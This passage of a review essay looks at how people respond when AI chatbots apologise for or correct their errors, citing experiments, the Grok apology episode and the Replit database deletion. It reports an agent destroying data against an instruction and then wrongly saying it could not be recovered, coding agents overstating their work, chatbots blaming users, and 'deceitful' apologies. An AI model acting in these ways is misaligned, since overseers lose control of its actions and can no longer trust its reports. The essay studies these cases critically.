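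| 6 | Unsuitable clothes from a stylist (328) | 3.82 when it chose alone | 3.37 | 3.41 when it worked with the customer, against 3.48 for staff |

A higher number is better for the organisation in every row. People were consistently more forgiving of an ordinary algorithm than of a human. A general preference for companies that use algorithms does not explain this, because in a separate test with 403 participants, opinions of an investment company hardly depended on whether it used an algorithm or a human when nothing had gone wrong.

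Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that people hold an algorithm less responsible for harm because they see it as less able to think and intend. The car study supports this, as participants rated the algorithm lower than the employees on both mental ability and responsibility. These beliefs explained only part of the difference in participants' opinions of the carmaker.

The forgiveness disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, learned from data or worked interactively with customers. When the algorithm judged applicants' personalities, people were harsher on the university than if its staff had made the same error. Modern chatbots learn from data and hold conversations, and many have names, so AI companies should not expect the public to excuse a chatbot's mistake just because people excused the simpler algorithms in the table.

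A further study with 368 people tested two promises that the carmaker could make after an algorithm's error. Participants rated the carmaker at 4.71 when it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 when it promised more supervision by managers. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi advise marketers to publicise technological supervision and not supervision by managers. This may help an organisation's reputation, but the participants had no way of knowing which kind of supervision would prevent more faults, so an organisation that chose its safeguards by their popularity could easily choose the wrong ones.

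### Who gets the blame for a chatbot

Research on chatbots appears to contradict the finding that people forgive algorithms. *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel, 2023) reports three experiments in which customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them than when a human agent did. The customers thought the chatbot had no intentions and no control over what happened, so they did not hold it responsible.

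Both sets of researchers therefore found that people assign little responsibility to a machine, but they differ over what happens to the rest of the blame. This may be partly because the studies compared machines with different kinds of human. A customer who gets bad service from one agent can blame that agent and not the company, whereas Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi mostly described errors by "employees" or "managers", who are harder to separate from the company. The studies also measured different things, and a customer can hold a company responsible for a failure but still have a fairly good opinion of it. Finally, chatbots are interactive, and Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found no extra forgiveness for interactive algorithms.

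These differences explain most of the conflict, but the two papers still differ on humanlike design. Naming an algorithm Charles made people think worse of the investment company, whereas Pavone and colleagues suggest that a humanlike appearance might reduce the blame a company receives. A name and a face may have different effects, or people may shift blame from the company to a humanlike chatbot and still think worse of the company. Researchers could test this by describing the same failure to all participants, varying the chatbot's name and face, and measuring both blame and opinion of the company.

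A YouGov survey of 18,000 people in 17 markets asked who is responsible for making sure a chatbot's information is accurate. According to Research Live's *Brands deemed 'most to blame' for chatbot errors, study suggests*, 54% said the company using the chatbot, 26% said the developer, 3% said customers and 3% said nobody was to blame. This suggests that most people would not agree with a company that blamed its supplier for a chatbot's error.

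YouGov also asked whether companies should be held responsible for false information from different sources, and 71% said yes for chatbots, 76% for customer service staff and 79% for websites. People may be slightly more lenient about chatbots, but the gap is small and most reject the distinction that Air Canada tried to draw in Jake Moffatt's case. Britain had the highest figure for chatbots, at 81%, and France the lowest, at 57%. French respondents were also the least likely to hold companies responsible for their websites, so their answer about chatbots is only partly about AI.

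The survey is also consistent with the experiments. Its respondents judged who ought to be responsible in general, and people can believe that a company is responsible for its chatbot while feeling less angry about a particular mistake.

These feelings also depend on what the company says. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 586 Americans a news story about a fictitious airline's faulty chatbot. Different versions of the story attributed the fault to the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline always replied by blaming customers for misusing the chatbot, much as Microsoft first did with Tay, but only some replies expressed empathy.

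The airline's reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7 when its reply expressed empathy, regardless of whom the story had blamed. Without empathy, it averaged 3.96 when the story had also blamed customers and 3.46 when the story had blamed someone else. An empathetic reply can therefore improve a company's reputation even when the company accepts no responsibility and offers customers nothing that Smith would count as an apology. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues did not test an apology, so the result does not show that blaming customers is the airline's best choice.

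### The incentive to stay silent

A company that cares only about its reputation might hide an error if exposure is unlikely. Suppose the company would lose 4 units of trust by disclosing the error, and 10 if a customer or journalist exposed it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected loss from staying silent is 10*p*. The company will therefore disclose the error when 10*p* is greater than 4, or when the chance of exposure is above 40%.

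| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Better for the company's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 4 | Silence |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| 70% | 7 | 4 | Disclosure |

A chatbot's false answers will often belong in the top row, because they are private and few customers can tell they are wrong. Staying silent at a 5% risk of discovery would cost the shop with the false returns policy an eighth as much as disclosing the error. A false headline on a newspaper's front page is much harder to hide.

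The numbers 4 and 10 in the calculation are invented. Freitag and colleagues' results support the assumption that disclosure reduces trust somewhat, but give much less support to the assumption that exposure reduces it more. The CBC lost 0.11 points by retracting the story unprompted and 0.14 by retracting it after the outsider's question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On those figures, an outlet that expected to retract once challenged would lose less by retracting unprompted only if the chance of exposure were above 79%. If the outlet could ignore the challenge, it would lose only 0.06, so staying silent would always lose it less.

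But the outsider in that experiment only raised doubts, and did not accuse the CBC of knowingly concealing that the story was false. Such an accusation could turn a competence violation into an integrity violation. Kim and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with this, since a guilty applicant did worse if she had denied the accusation. Silence is not the same as denial, though, and none of these experiments tested the case on which the figure of 10 depends, in which a company knows about an error, says nothing and is then found out.

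The threshold also depends on the costs. If a penalty for concealment doubled the cost of exposure from 10 to 20, disclosure would become worthwhile at a 20% chance of exposure. If instead a refund reduced the cost of disclosure from 4 to 3, the threshold would fall from 40% to 30%. The Uber coupons make such a reduction plausible, but those riders already knew what had gone wrong.

The calculation leaves out the people who believed the false answer. In the CBC experiment, the people misled gained far more from the retraction than the broadcaster lost, but a company that considers only its reputation ignores this gain. If it valued their benefit at 3 units, and exposure by others would come too late to help them, the net loss from disclosure would fall to 1 unit and the threshold to 10%. A company that valued the benefit at 4 units or more would disclose the error even if nobody else was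 likely to find it.

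## Experiments on apologies and corrections by AI systems

A company can admit a chatbot's error by writing to customers itself, much as Uber wrote to customers after late rides, or by having the chatbot deliver the message. A chatbot message costs almost nothing and reaches the customer who received the error, at least while the conversation is still open. Researchers have tested which words people prefer from a chatbot, who should deliver a correction, and whether an AI system should blame itself. Most measured people's opinions of the system, and few checked whether those opinions were correct.

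### Which apology people prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people scripted conversations between a chatbot and an invented user called Alice. The chatbot made three kinds of error:

- It gave the wrong time for a booking because it had ignored a difference in time zones.
- It recommended an academic article that did not exist.
- It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. Alice asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

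After each error, participants saw two apologies and chose the one they preferred. Each participant made nine choices, covering every pairing of rote, explanatory and empathic apologies. The same repair followed every apology for a given error, so only the wording of the apology differed.

| Error | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
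| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Biased advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic ahead of both others |

About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. But about 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem after the biased advice, when the chatbot plausibly attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data.

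Participants who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while those who did not were more likely to choose rote ones. Most people who chose a rote apology liked that it was short.

After inventing an article, the chatbot explained that it made mistakes because it generated responses from patterns in its training data without checking them. It then recommended another article. If the explanation was true, it was also a reason to doubt the new recommendation, which may be partly why explanations did not clearly do best here.

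In the experiment, though, the new article was real. Every repair succeeded, and Alice always replied, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" A real user who had just caught a chatbot inventing a source would need to check the next one. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, but a deployed chatbot has to generate its own and may get the cause wrong.

The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether it changed their trust in the chatbot or their use of it. Every apology tested included the word "sorry" or an equivalent, so the experiment also can't show whether a chatbot needs to say it. An older experiment, *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), compared messages with and without an expression of regret. Trust in a software teammate recovered significantly only when its message expressed regret, and it recovered more when the message also explained the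 error.

### Who should deliver the correction

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. During the conversation, Drew made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, chatted with Drew a little longer and then received a correction.

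A third of the participants received the correction from Drew, and the others received it from a webpage or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The participants then rated the claim again and gave their opinion of Drew. All the ratings used seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief in the claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
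| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections reduced false belief about equally, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. But people thought Drew was more trustworthy and expert when it corrected itself, and some took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One participant in the group that heard from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up an intention to lie.

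This suggests that the shop whose chatbot gave out a false returns policy could correct customers' beliefs as well with a webpage as with the chatbot, if customers read the page. Everyone in the experiment saw the correction, so the experiment did not measure how many more people the chatbot would reach.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that did not damage Drew's credibility. Their experiment does not establish this, because participants did not rate Drew's trustworthiness before the error. The results are consistent with an initial rating of 6 out of 7, in which case self-correction lowered the rating by about 0.4 points and the other corrections lowered it by about 1.2. They are also consistent with an initial rating of 5, in which case self-correction raised the rating by about 0.6 and the other corrections lowered it by only about 0.2.

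The CBC kept more trust when its readers saw no retraction. This experiment cannot show whether Drew would have kept more trust by saying nothing, because every group that heard the false claim also received a correction. It supports only the narrower conclusion that a chatbot whose error will come out anyway will look better if it corrects the error itself.

Some participants are also missing from the results. Sen and Lee report 99 within-group degrees of freedom for their main comparisons. This equals the number of people analysed minus the number of groups, so with three groups they analysed 102 people. They do not explain what happened to the other 18. The loss would matter most if it was related to the type of correction, for example if people who disliked Drew were more likely to leave one group than another.

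Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. The correlation was modest (0.38), and the difference from Dr. Kerry's group was only just statistically significant. Each of those groups had about 33 people, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a chatbot around it. Encouraging personal conversation for this reason would also be worrying, since users who are more open to Drew's corrections may be more open to its errors too.

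The most important limit is that Drew's correction was always right, because the researchers had chosen a common misconception and written an accurate reply to it. A real chatbot can replace a correct answer with a false one, especially if a user objects. Sen and Lee's participants might have admired that kind of "self-correction" just as much, since few of them could have checked it during the conversation.

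### Why people may give up on an AI adviser

In Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments, people judged companies more leniently for errors by simple algorithms than for errors by staff. Other research has found that people are less forgiving when deciding whether to take the algorithm's advice again.

Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans* describes an experiment at the University of Wisconsin in which 160 students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms. Each student received advice from either a computer system or a human specialist, and at first the students trusted both kinds of adviser equally. After seven of the 14 trials, the adviser gave them bad advice. Many of the students advised by the computer then stopped using it.

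Two later experiments added apologies. Participants estimated weights, which have a correct answer, or rated attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. An AI system or a human expert advised them, made an obvious error, and either apologised or did nothing. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who guessed 60 kg, heard 80 kg and settled on 70 kg would score 0.5, and someone who ignored the advice would score 0.

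*Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that average reliance fell by 0.45 after an AI system made an error and apologised, and by 0.34 after a human did. A simple apology from the AI system did not significantly restore reliance. The fall was larger for tasks with a correct answer, where people may have expected the system to do well.

These results are compatible with people's more lenient opinions of companies. People can think an algorithm is not to blame for an error and still expect it to repeat the error. They may expect a human expert to learn from an embarrassing mistake but assume that a program's abilities are fixed.

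The difference appeared only in participants' behaviour, so asking them only how they felt would have missed it. Their stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more after an AI system's error than after a human's.

### Whether an AI system should blame itself

People generally respond better to someone who accepts the blame for a failure of competence than to someone who blames circumstances. Researchers have tested several times whether this is also true of AI systems, and the results appear to conflict.

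In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had people make 40 investment choices with advice from an AI agent. After an error, a humanlike agent repaired trust better by blaming itself (an internal attribution) than by blaming outside factors (an external attribution). The reverse was true for a machinelike agent.

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, found a different pattern among 512 people in China. Participants imagined asking an AI doctor about fish oil and received advice that conflicted with what they knew. The doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for not providing enough. The doctor appeared either as a humanlike character or as an ordinary ChatGPT window.

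When the doctor looked human, average trust was about the same whether it blamed itself (4.01 out of 7) or the user (4.06). In the plain window, trust was clearly higher when it blamed itself (3.96 versus 3.49). Kim and Song found the opposite for machinelike agents. Chen and colleagues reverse Kim and Song's finding for humanlike agents when they describe it, which makes the two studies look more consistent than they are.

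In the advice-taking experiments that OwnYourAI summarises, attributing an error to an external cause restored reliance on the AI system better than attributing it to the system itself, but only for tasks with a correct answer.

Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares what the systems actually said:

| Experiment | "Internal" cause | "External" cause | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
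| Kim and Song (2021) | The agent itself | Something other than the agent | Internal for humanlike agents, external for machinelike ones |
| Chen and colleagues | The system retrieved inaccurate information | The user provided too little information | Internal in a plain window, no clear difference for a humanlike doctor |
| OwnYourAI's summary | The tool did not yet support certain features of the image | The information fed into the AI had not included similar images | External, in tasks with a correct answer |

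A fault in the AI system's information counts as internal in Chen and colleagues' experiment and as external in the advice-taking ones. In both cases, blaming the information worked better than the alternative explanation, at least in the conditions where the attribution clearly mattered. People may prefer being told that an AI system had poor data to being told that it lacks an ability or that they asked the question badly. If so, the two findings are similar despite their opposite labels.

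This cannot explain the difference between Kim and Song's humanlike and machinelike agents. Another possible reason is that people use an apology to predict whether the next answer will be right. If an adviser can learn, blaming itself suggests that it has found a fault and will correct it. If it can't learn, blaming itself suggests that the fault is permanent, and blaming an outside cause is more reassuring because that cause may not recur.

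Kim and Song's follow-up, *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023), supports this. It repeated the investment game with 150 people and varied whether they believed AI could improve. An error damaged trust less among people who believed AI could improve. Trust recovered most when people believed AI could not learn and the agent blamed an outside cause. People may also expect a humanlike agent to learn more, which would fit the earlier result, but this is a guess.

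*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), an older voice-assistant study with only 37 participants, found support for self-blame. The result fits Kim and Song's pattern, since voices make software seem more human, but it is far from conclusive.

Tone can matter as much as the cause given for the error. Chen and colleagues had the AI doctor respond either with detailed advice on doses or with sympathy, including a promise to "always be here with you". Overall, sympathy restored slightly more trust than information. Of the eight versions tested, trust ended highest (4.38) when a humanlike doctor blamed the user and offered sympathy, and lowest (3.36) when messages in a plain window blamed the user and offered information.

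Chen and colleagues conclude that AI doctors do not always need to take full responsibility. That is reasonable when the patient has left something out, because the patient needs to know what to add. But a company could use the same result to justify a chatbot that comforts people while wrongly blaming them for its errors. A patient who accepted the blame would rewrite the question and might trust the next wrong dose.

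None of the versions came close to fully restoring trust. Average trust was 5.35 before the error, 3.19 after it and 3.88 at the end, so people recovered about a third of the trust they had lost. Even that recovery may not be due to the apologies, since everyone received some kind of repair, leaving no comparison group. The choice of attribution changed trust by only 0.22 points overall, about a tenth of the original fall.

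### Explanations and recovery over time

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after the apology, but an explanation may need time to work. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to put out fires in a computer game with the help of a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building.

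Players rated their trust out of 10 throughout the game:

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial fall in trust, but by the end trust had almost fully recovered in the group that received it. If the experiment had stopped after the refusal, the explanation would have seemed nearly useless.

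However, the robot had not made an error. It had a good reason to refuse and gave that reason truthfully, so players who regained their trust were right to do so. An AI system that gives a false answer usually has no such excuse, and a full explanation of its error may reveal a weakness that people should continue to worry about.

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, studied actual errors. In their main experiment, 294 South Korean investors received advice in three rounds of an imaginary investment task. The advice was good in the first round, but in the second, two-thirds received bad advice and saw their chosen fund lose money. Half of them then received an explanation of the loss, which mentioned problems such as a fall in biotechnology shares and the effect of interest rates.

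Han and Ko conclude that the explanations helped to repair trust, because trust rose significantly more between the second and third rounds in the group that received one. Trust at the start and end gives a different impression:

| Group | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error without explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

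The two groups that saw an error finished only 0.02 points apart in trust, although the group that received an explanation regained more. That group must therefore have lost more trust after the error, before it saw the explanation. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this difference was probably due to chance, and a group that has fallen further by chance will tend to recover more even without an explanation.

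Both of these groups also ended with more trust than they started with. Han and Ko suggest that people may have become more comfortable with the task. Another good recommendation in the third round could also have helped. Either would make the explanation less important than it seems from the main result.

The three groups also appear to combine people who had an AI adviser with people who had a human one, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI systems in particular benefit from explaining their errors. Participants with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the error and regained more later, which suggests that some were judging the adviser's performance and not just its manner.

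A 2026 experiment provides better evidence that explanations affect behaviour. TU Dortmund, a German university, reports that 261 people used AI agents that simulated a failure and then responded in ways meant to repair the relationship. Humanlike responses and explanations restored stated trust to a similar degree, but people were significantly more likely to continue using an agent that had given an explanation. As in the advice-taking experiments, people's stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour.

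### When the errors continue

People believe an apology most easily the first time. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes a warehouse game that Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert used to test what happens after repeated errors. A player and a robot processed ten boxes. The robot picked each box, and the player checked its serial number against a screen. A wrong box wasted time, and the team lost a point if the player let it through.

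The robot made three errors and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. In an earlier version of the experiment, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, the robot promised, "I'll do better next time and get the right box", and denied its error by saying that the box had been correct and "something else must have gone wrong".

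After three errors, no apology, explanation, promise or denial had fully restored people's opinion of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises performed about equally, and denials were consistently the worst. Esterwood and Robert measured these opinions only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot show when the responses stopped working. Webb and colleagues also point out that people may not have had time to recover before the next error. In a related study, Esterwood and Robert measured trust after each error and found that the responses made a significant difference only after the second error.

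Better wording would not solve this, because the robot promised to get the right box and then picked another wrong one. Players had good reason to stop believing it, as Uber's customers did after a second late ride. It would be more worrying if an apology still restored full trust after the third error.

A system that improves gives people a better reason to trust it again. Sen and Lee cite a 2024 experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which people who were shown that an AI system had improved came to trust it more than they had initially. Earlier research had rarely examined the effect of showing people such improvement.

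### Whether restored trust matches the system's accuracy

In nearly all these experiments, higher trust counts as a success. That makes sense if people have overreacted to an error. A student who ignores a good forecasting program because of one bad answer will probably make worse forecasts alone, so an apology that persuades the student to use it again helps. But Harland and colleagues warn that too much trust can lead people to rely on a system when they should not. Researchers can distinguish warranted trust from excessive trust only if they measure whether people follow the system's good advice and reject its bad advice.

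Suppose an AI adviser makes an error, then answers 100 more questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The table compares three invented outcomes.

| Response to the error | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| Apology that raises trust in every answer | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80 |
| Explanation that helps people recognise weak answers | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62 |

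The apology produces the most reliance, so most trust-repair experiments would favour it. But people who receive it follow four times as many wrong answers as those who receive the explanation, and fewer right ones. The apology makes them more willing to take advice but no better at judging it. It could still be better than no response if they would otherwise guess badly, but the explanation would help them more.

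Some results suggest that apologies sometimes raise trust without good reason. One of Sen and Lee's participants took Drew's self-correction as evidence that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Drew had not learned anything, since the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. Drew's eventual right answer was some evidence in its favour, but it was no evidence about Drew's next claim on another subject.

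In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, sympathy from an AI doctor that looked human restored more trust than detailed advice did, although sympathy does not help a patient judge whether the next dose will be correct. The experiment measured patients' opinions of the doctor but did not test whether those who trusted it most would also have been the most likely to follow a dangerous recommendation.

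The advice-taking research also considers whether an AI system might blame an outside cause for its own error. According to OwnYourAI's summary, such "deceitful" apologies might be acceptable in some cases, for example to keep the user of a navigation system calm in a dangerous situation. But the system could calm a driver without lying about the cause, and a driver who wrongly believes that the maps are sound may follow the next bad instruction when stopping would be safer.

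Han and Ko call for research on the quality of people's decisions, and the tools for it already exist. Researchers could include both good and bad advice in Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust. They could then see whether people who had received the same apology came to rely more on a repaired system than on an unrepaired one.

Sen and Lee's experiment would need only one more group to test whether people reward self-correction even when it misinforms them. Drew would tell these participants something true about spinach and later "correct" it with a falsehood. If they rated Drew as highly as the people who received a true correction did, they would be rewarding the act of self-correction itself.

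## Whether AI systems should issue their own apologies and retractions

Participants in Sen and Lee's study had a higher opinion of a chatbot that corrected itself, although the researchers had written both the error and the correction. In ordinary use, a chatbot will generate an apology for almost anyone who asks. Around the start of 2026, several news organisations mistook one such apology for a statement by the company that ran the chatbot.

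### Grok's apology and non-apology

On 28 December 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Many other users were asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. A few days later someone told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened. Grok wrote, "It was a failure in safeguards, and I'm sorry for any harm caused", and claimed that xAI was reviewing the matter.

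Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote that too: "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* prints both letters and reports that other users asked for the apology in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks. The two letters differed because the requests did, so neither is evidence of what anyone at xAI thought.

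Many news outlets reported only the apology. Newsweek wrote in its headline that Grok "apologizes", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* attributed an admission to the company based on Grok's replies to users. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* said that "the people behind" the chatbot had apologised, but they had not. Reuters later changed its headline, which had begun "Grok says".

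xAI answered reporters with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". According to Futurism, Musk was silent too, apart from agreeing that the trend was "way funnier" than an earlier craze for AI images. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that the headlines shielded the company. Readers who saw "Grok apologizes" could easily believe that someone at xAI had recognised the problem and was working on it, and would then have less reason to ask what its executives were doing. Meanwhile Grok went on producing the images. On 6 January reporters from Wired counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or undressed to some degree in under five minutes, as Techdirt recounts.

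The critics are right that a company's statement has to come from the company. The journalists have a partial excuse, because xAI had published its own apology on Grok's account in July 2025, which made it harder to tell the company's words from the chatbot's. But a reporter who read the user's request above the letter would have known that the chatbot wrote it.

Any protection the letter gave xAI was brief. By 6 January Grok faced a backlash from governments around the world (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Two days later X limited image generation to paying users. The New York Times (2026) reports that X later announced it would no longer let people prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The part of the announcement the newspaper quotes declares "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation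 and unwanted sexual content, which is a value-declaring statement in Smith's sense and admits no blame. The fullest apology the girls' families could have read was written by a chatbot that would also have written the opposite if asked.

### The argument that chatbots cannot apologise

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that a chatbot can offer at most a rote apology. They try to show that it lacks something every genuine apology needs. They do not rely on Smith's twelve features of an ideal apology, because a chatbot could fall short of that ideal, as most people do, and still apologise.

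One argument against AI systems issuing their own apologies starts from the idea that apologising is an act. The philosopher J. L. Austin called utterances such as "I apologise" performative, because a person who says them in the right circumstances performs an act, as a judge does when passing a verdict. The speaker's role can matter, since a spectator who shouts "Guilty!" does not convict anyone. So even if a chatbot could make true statements, it might still lack the standing to apologise.

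An apology also requires the speaker to believe "I did this, and it was wrong". Chatbots write "I" fluently because they learned from text in which people do, but copying someone's first-person words does not give the copier the same beliefs about itself. If a friend tells you "I am angry", for example, you conclude that your friend is angry, not that you are.

The rest of the argument is about moral agency. People apologise to repair relationships, and accepting an apology means treating the other party as answerable for past behaviour and able to keep a promise about the future. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots cannot make plans or sustain a relationship, partly because many keep nothing from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot does better next time, that does not show that its apology expressed a decision to improve.

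They also observe that chatbots apologise whether or not they have done anything wrong. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" before the user had said what the question was. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, it attributed the assumption to "a subconscious bias on my part". A person might explain the mistake this way, but the explanation is probably incorrect for Gemini.

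This last point is the easiest to test and counts most against present chatbots. The claims about belief are more open to dispute. The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think that advanced chatbots probably contain something at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt this, and reply that such beliefs would be enough for assertions but not for apologies.

People ask companies to apologise even though companies have no feelings or first-person thoughts. But a company has directors who can decide to accept blame, money to pay for the damage, and a legal duty to keep its contracts, while a chatbot has none of these. This difference explains why Meta's apology to Robby Starbuck meant something and Grok's letter did not, and the explanation doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds.

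### Pretence, and corrections without remorse

Some philosophers accept that chatbots cannot literally assert anything but think people may reasonably treat their output as if it were assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call this quasi-testimony, and Fintan Mallory describes it as a kind of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues compare it to using Orion's belt to find a star, where the pretence is useful even if nobody believes there is a hunter in the sky. In the same way, a customer can learn a company's returns policy by pretending that its chatbot is telling her what the policy is.

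Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry has no comparable use, though it may seem natural to say that chatbots offer quasi-apologies too. The pretence lets the customer imagine things about the chatbot, but teaches her nothing about returns, headphones or anything else outside the chatbot.

Users could still learn something from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more strongly for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had been right. Suppose customers challenge 20 of a chatbot's answers, of which ten are wrong. If it apologises for all 20, each answer it apologises for still has an even chance of being wrong. If it apologises for nine of the wrong answers and one of the right ones, that chance rises to 90%. Customers could then treat an apology as a sign of error without believing that anyone was sorry.

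A correction such as "You were told that you could return opened goods. You cannot" only needs to be accurate, whether a person or a chatbot issues it. The argument against chatbot apologies therefore barely applies to corrections. Magnus and colleagues also mention the view that chatbots should not use first-person pronouns, which would prevent misleading apologies but still allow corrections. The paper does not insist on this restriction, since apologetic wording may make a chatbot easier to use.

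Retractions are harder to classify because they both warn people that a statement is unreliable, which an AI system can do accurately, and withdraw it on behalf of whoever made it, which takes authority. A journal's editors, for example, have the authority to retract its articles. A shop's chatbot could tell a customer to disregard its earlier answer, but whether the shop still had to honour that answer would depend on the law and the shop.

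The organisation can also write the apology itself and have the chatbot deliver it. If the shop's manager writes "We misinformed you, and we will refund you" and has the chatbot send it to everyone affected, the apology is the shop's, just as it would be in a letter, because someone with the power to keep the promise decided to make it.

### What memory would change

Some of these premises describe chatbots as they were in 2024, when Magnus and colleagues collected most of their examples. The premise most likely to become outdated is that a chatbot cannot carry a commitment from one conversation to the next. Magnus and colleagues already acknowledge that better versions can draw on earlier conversations, though users may not have this feature or know whether they have it.

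Suppose the shop's chatbot records its mistake about opened goods and, for the next year, checks the returns page before every answer on the subject. It has then done what its apology promised, and it did so because of the record. This partly answers the objection that later improvement has nothing to do with the apology. Magnus and colleagues expect that future chatbots may credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors, which is part of what Smith requires under reform.

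Even if a shop's chatbot keeps a record of a promise it made to a customer, the shop could delete the record or switch to another supplier's chatbot overnight, and the promise would disappear. To rely on the promise, the customer would need the shop to make it. Longer memory therefore makes the system's behaviour more predictable without making the system answerable for it.

Better tracking of errors would weaken the complaint that chatbots apologise indiscriminately. A system that logged its actions and could tell its mistakes from the user's would also have something closer to first-person knowledge, though philosophers would still disagree about whether it believed anything. Memory would do least to weaken the remaining premises. Magnus and colleagues find it unclear how a system could share a commitment to a moral principle, even if it could name the right one, and they do not expect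 it to feel remorse. They warn that as the wording of apologies improves, more users may misunderstand them.

### Whether systems report their own errors

A system can correct itself only if it detects its error and reports it truthfully. A coding agent from the software company Replit, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, did this badly in July 2025. It had wiped the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had told it to make no changes without permission.

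Not all of the agent's accounts of the event were reliable. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes it as first reporting that the database "appears empty" and suggesting that "something happened" since Lemkin last logged in. The agent then admitted, correctly, that it had broken his instruction. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked. Hackaday repeated the false claim as fact.

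The confession was dramatic enough to make headlines, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* also reported an apology from Replit's chief executive. But the claim about recovery mattered more to Lemkin, since someone who believes data is gone may stop trying to get it back. flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* quotes the criticism that Lemkin should have read the manual. He could have, but the tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case rejected a similar argument from Air Canada.

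Lemkin also had the agent write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke calls forcing a model to admit its mistakes "a really bad idea". At the least, it is a poor way to investigate, because staff would still have to check every statement in such a letter against the records.

Newer research suggests that inaccurate reports are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports in which agents described their work to real developers, and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had backed down from after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent said it had repaired a database. It discovered that its repair had discarded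 every database command only after the user restarted the program, saw the same errors and complained.

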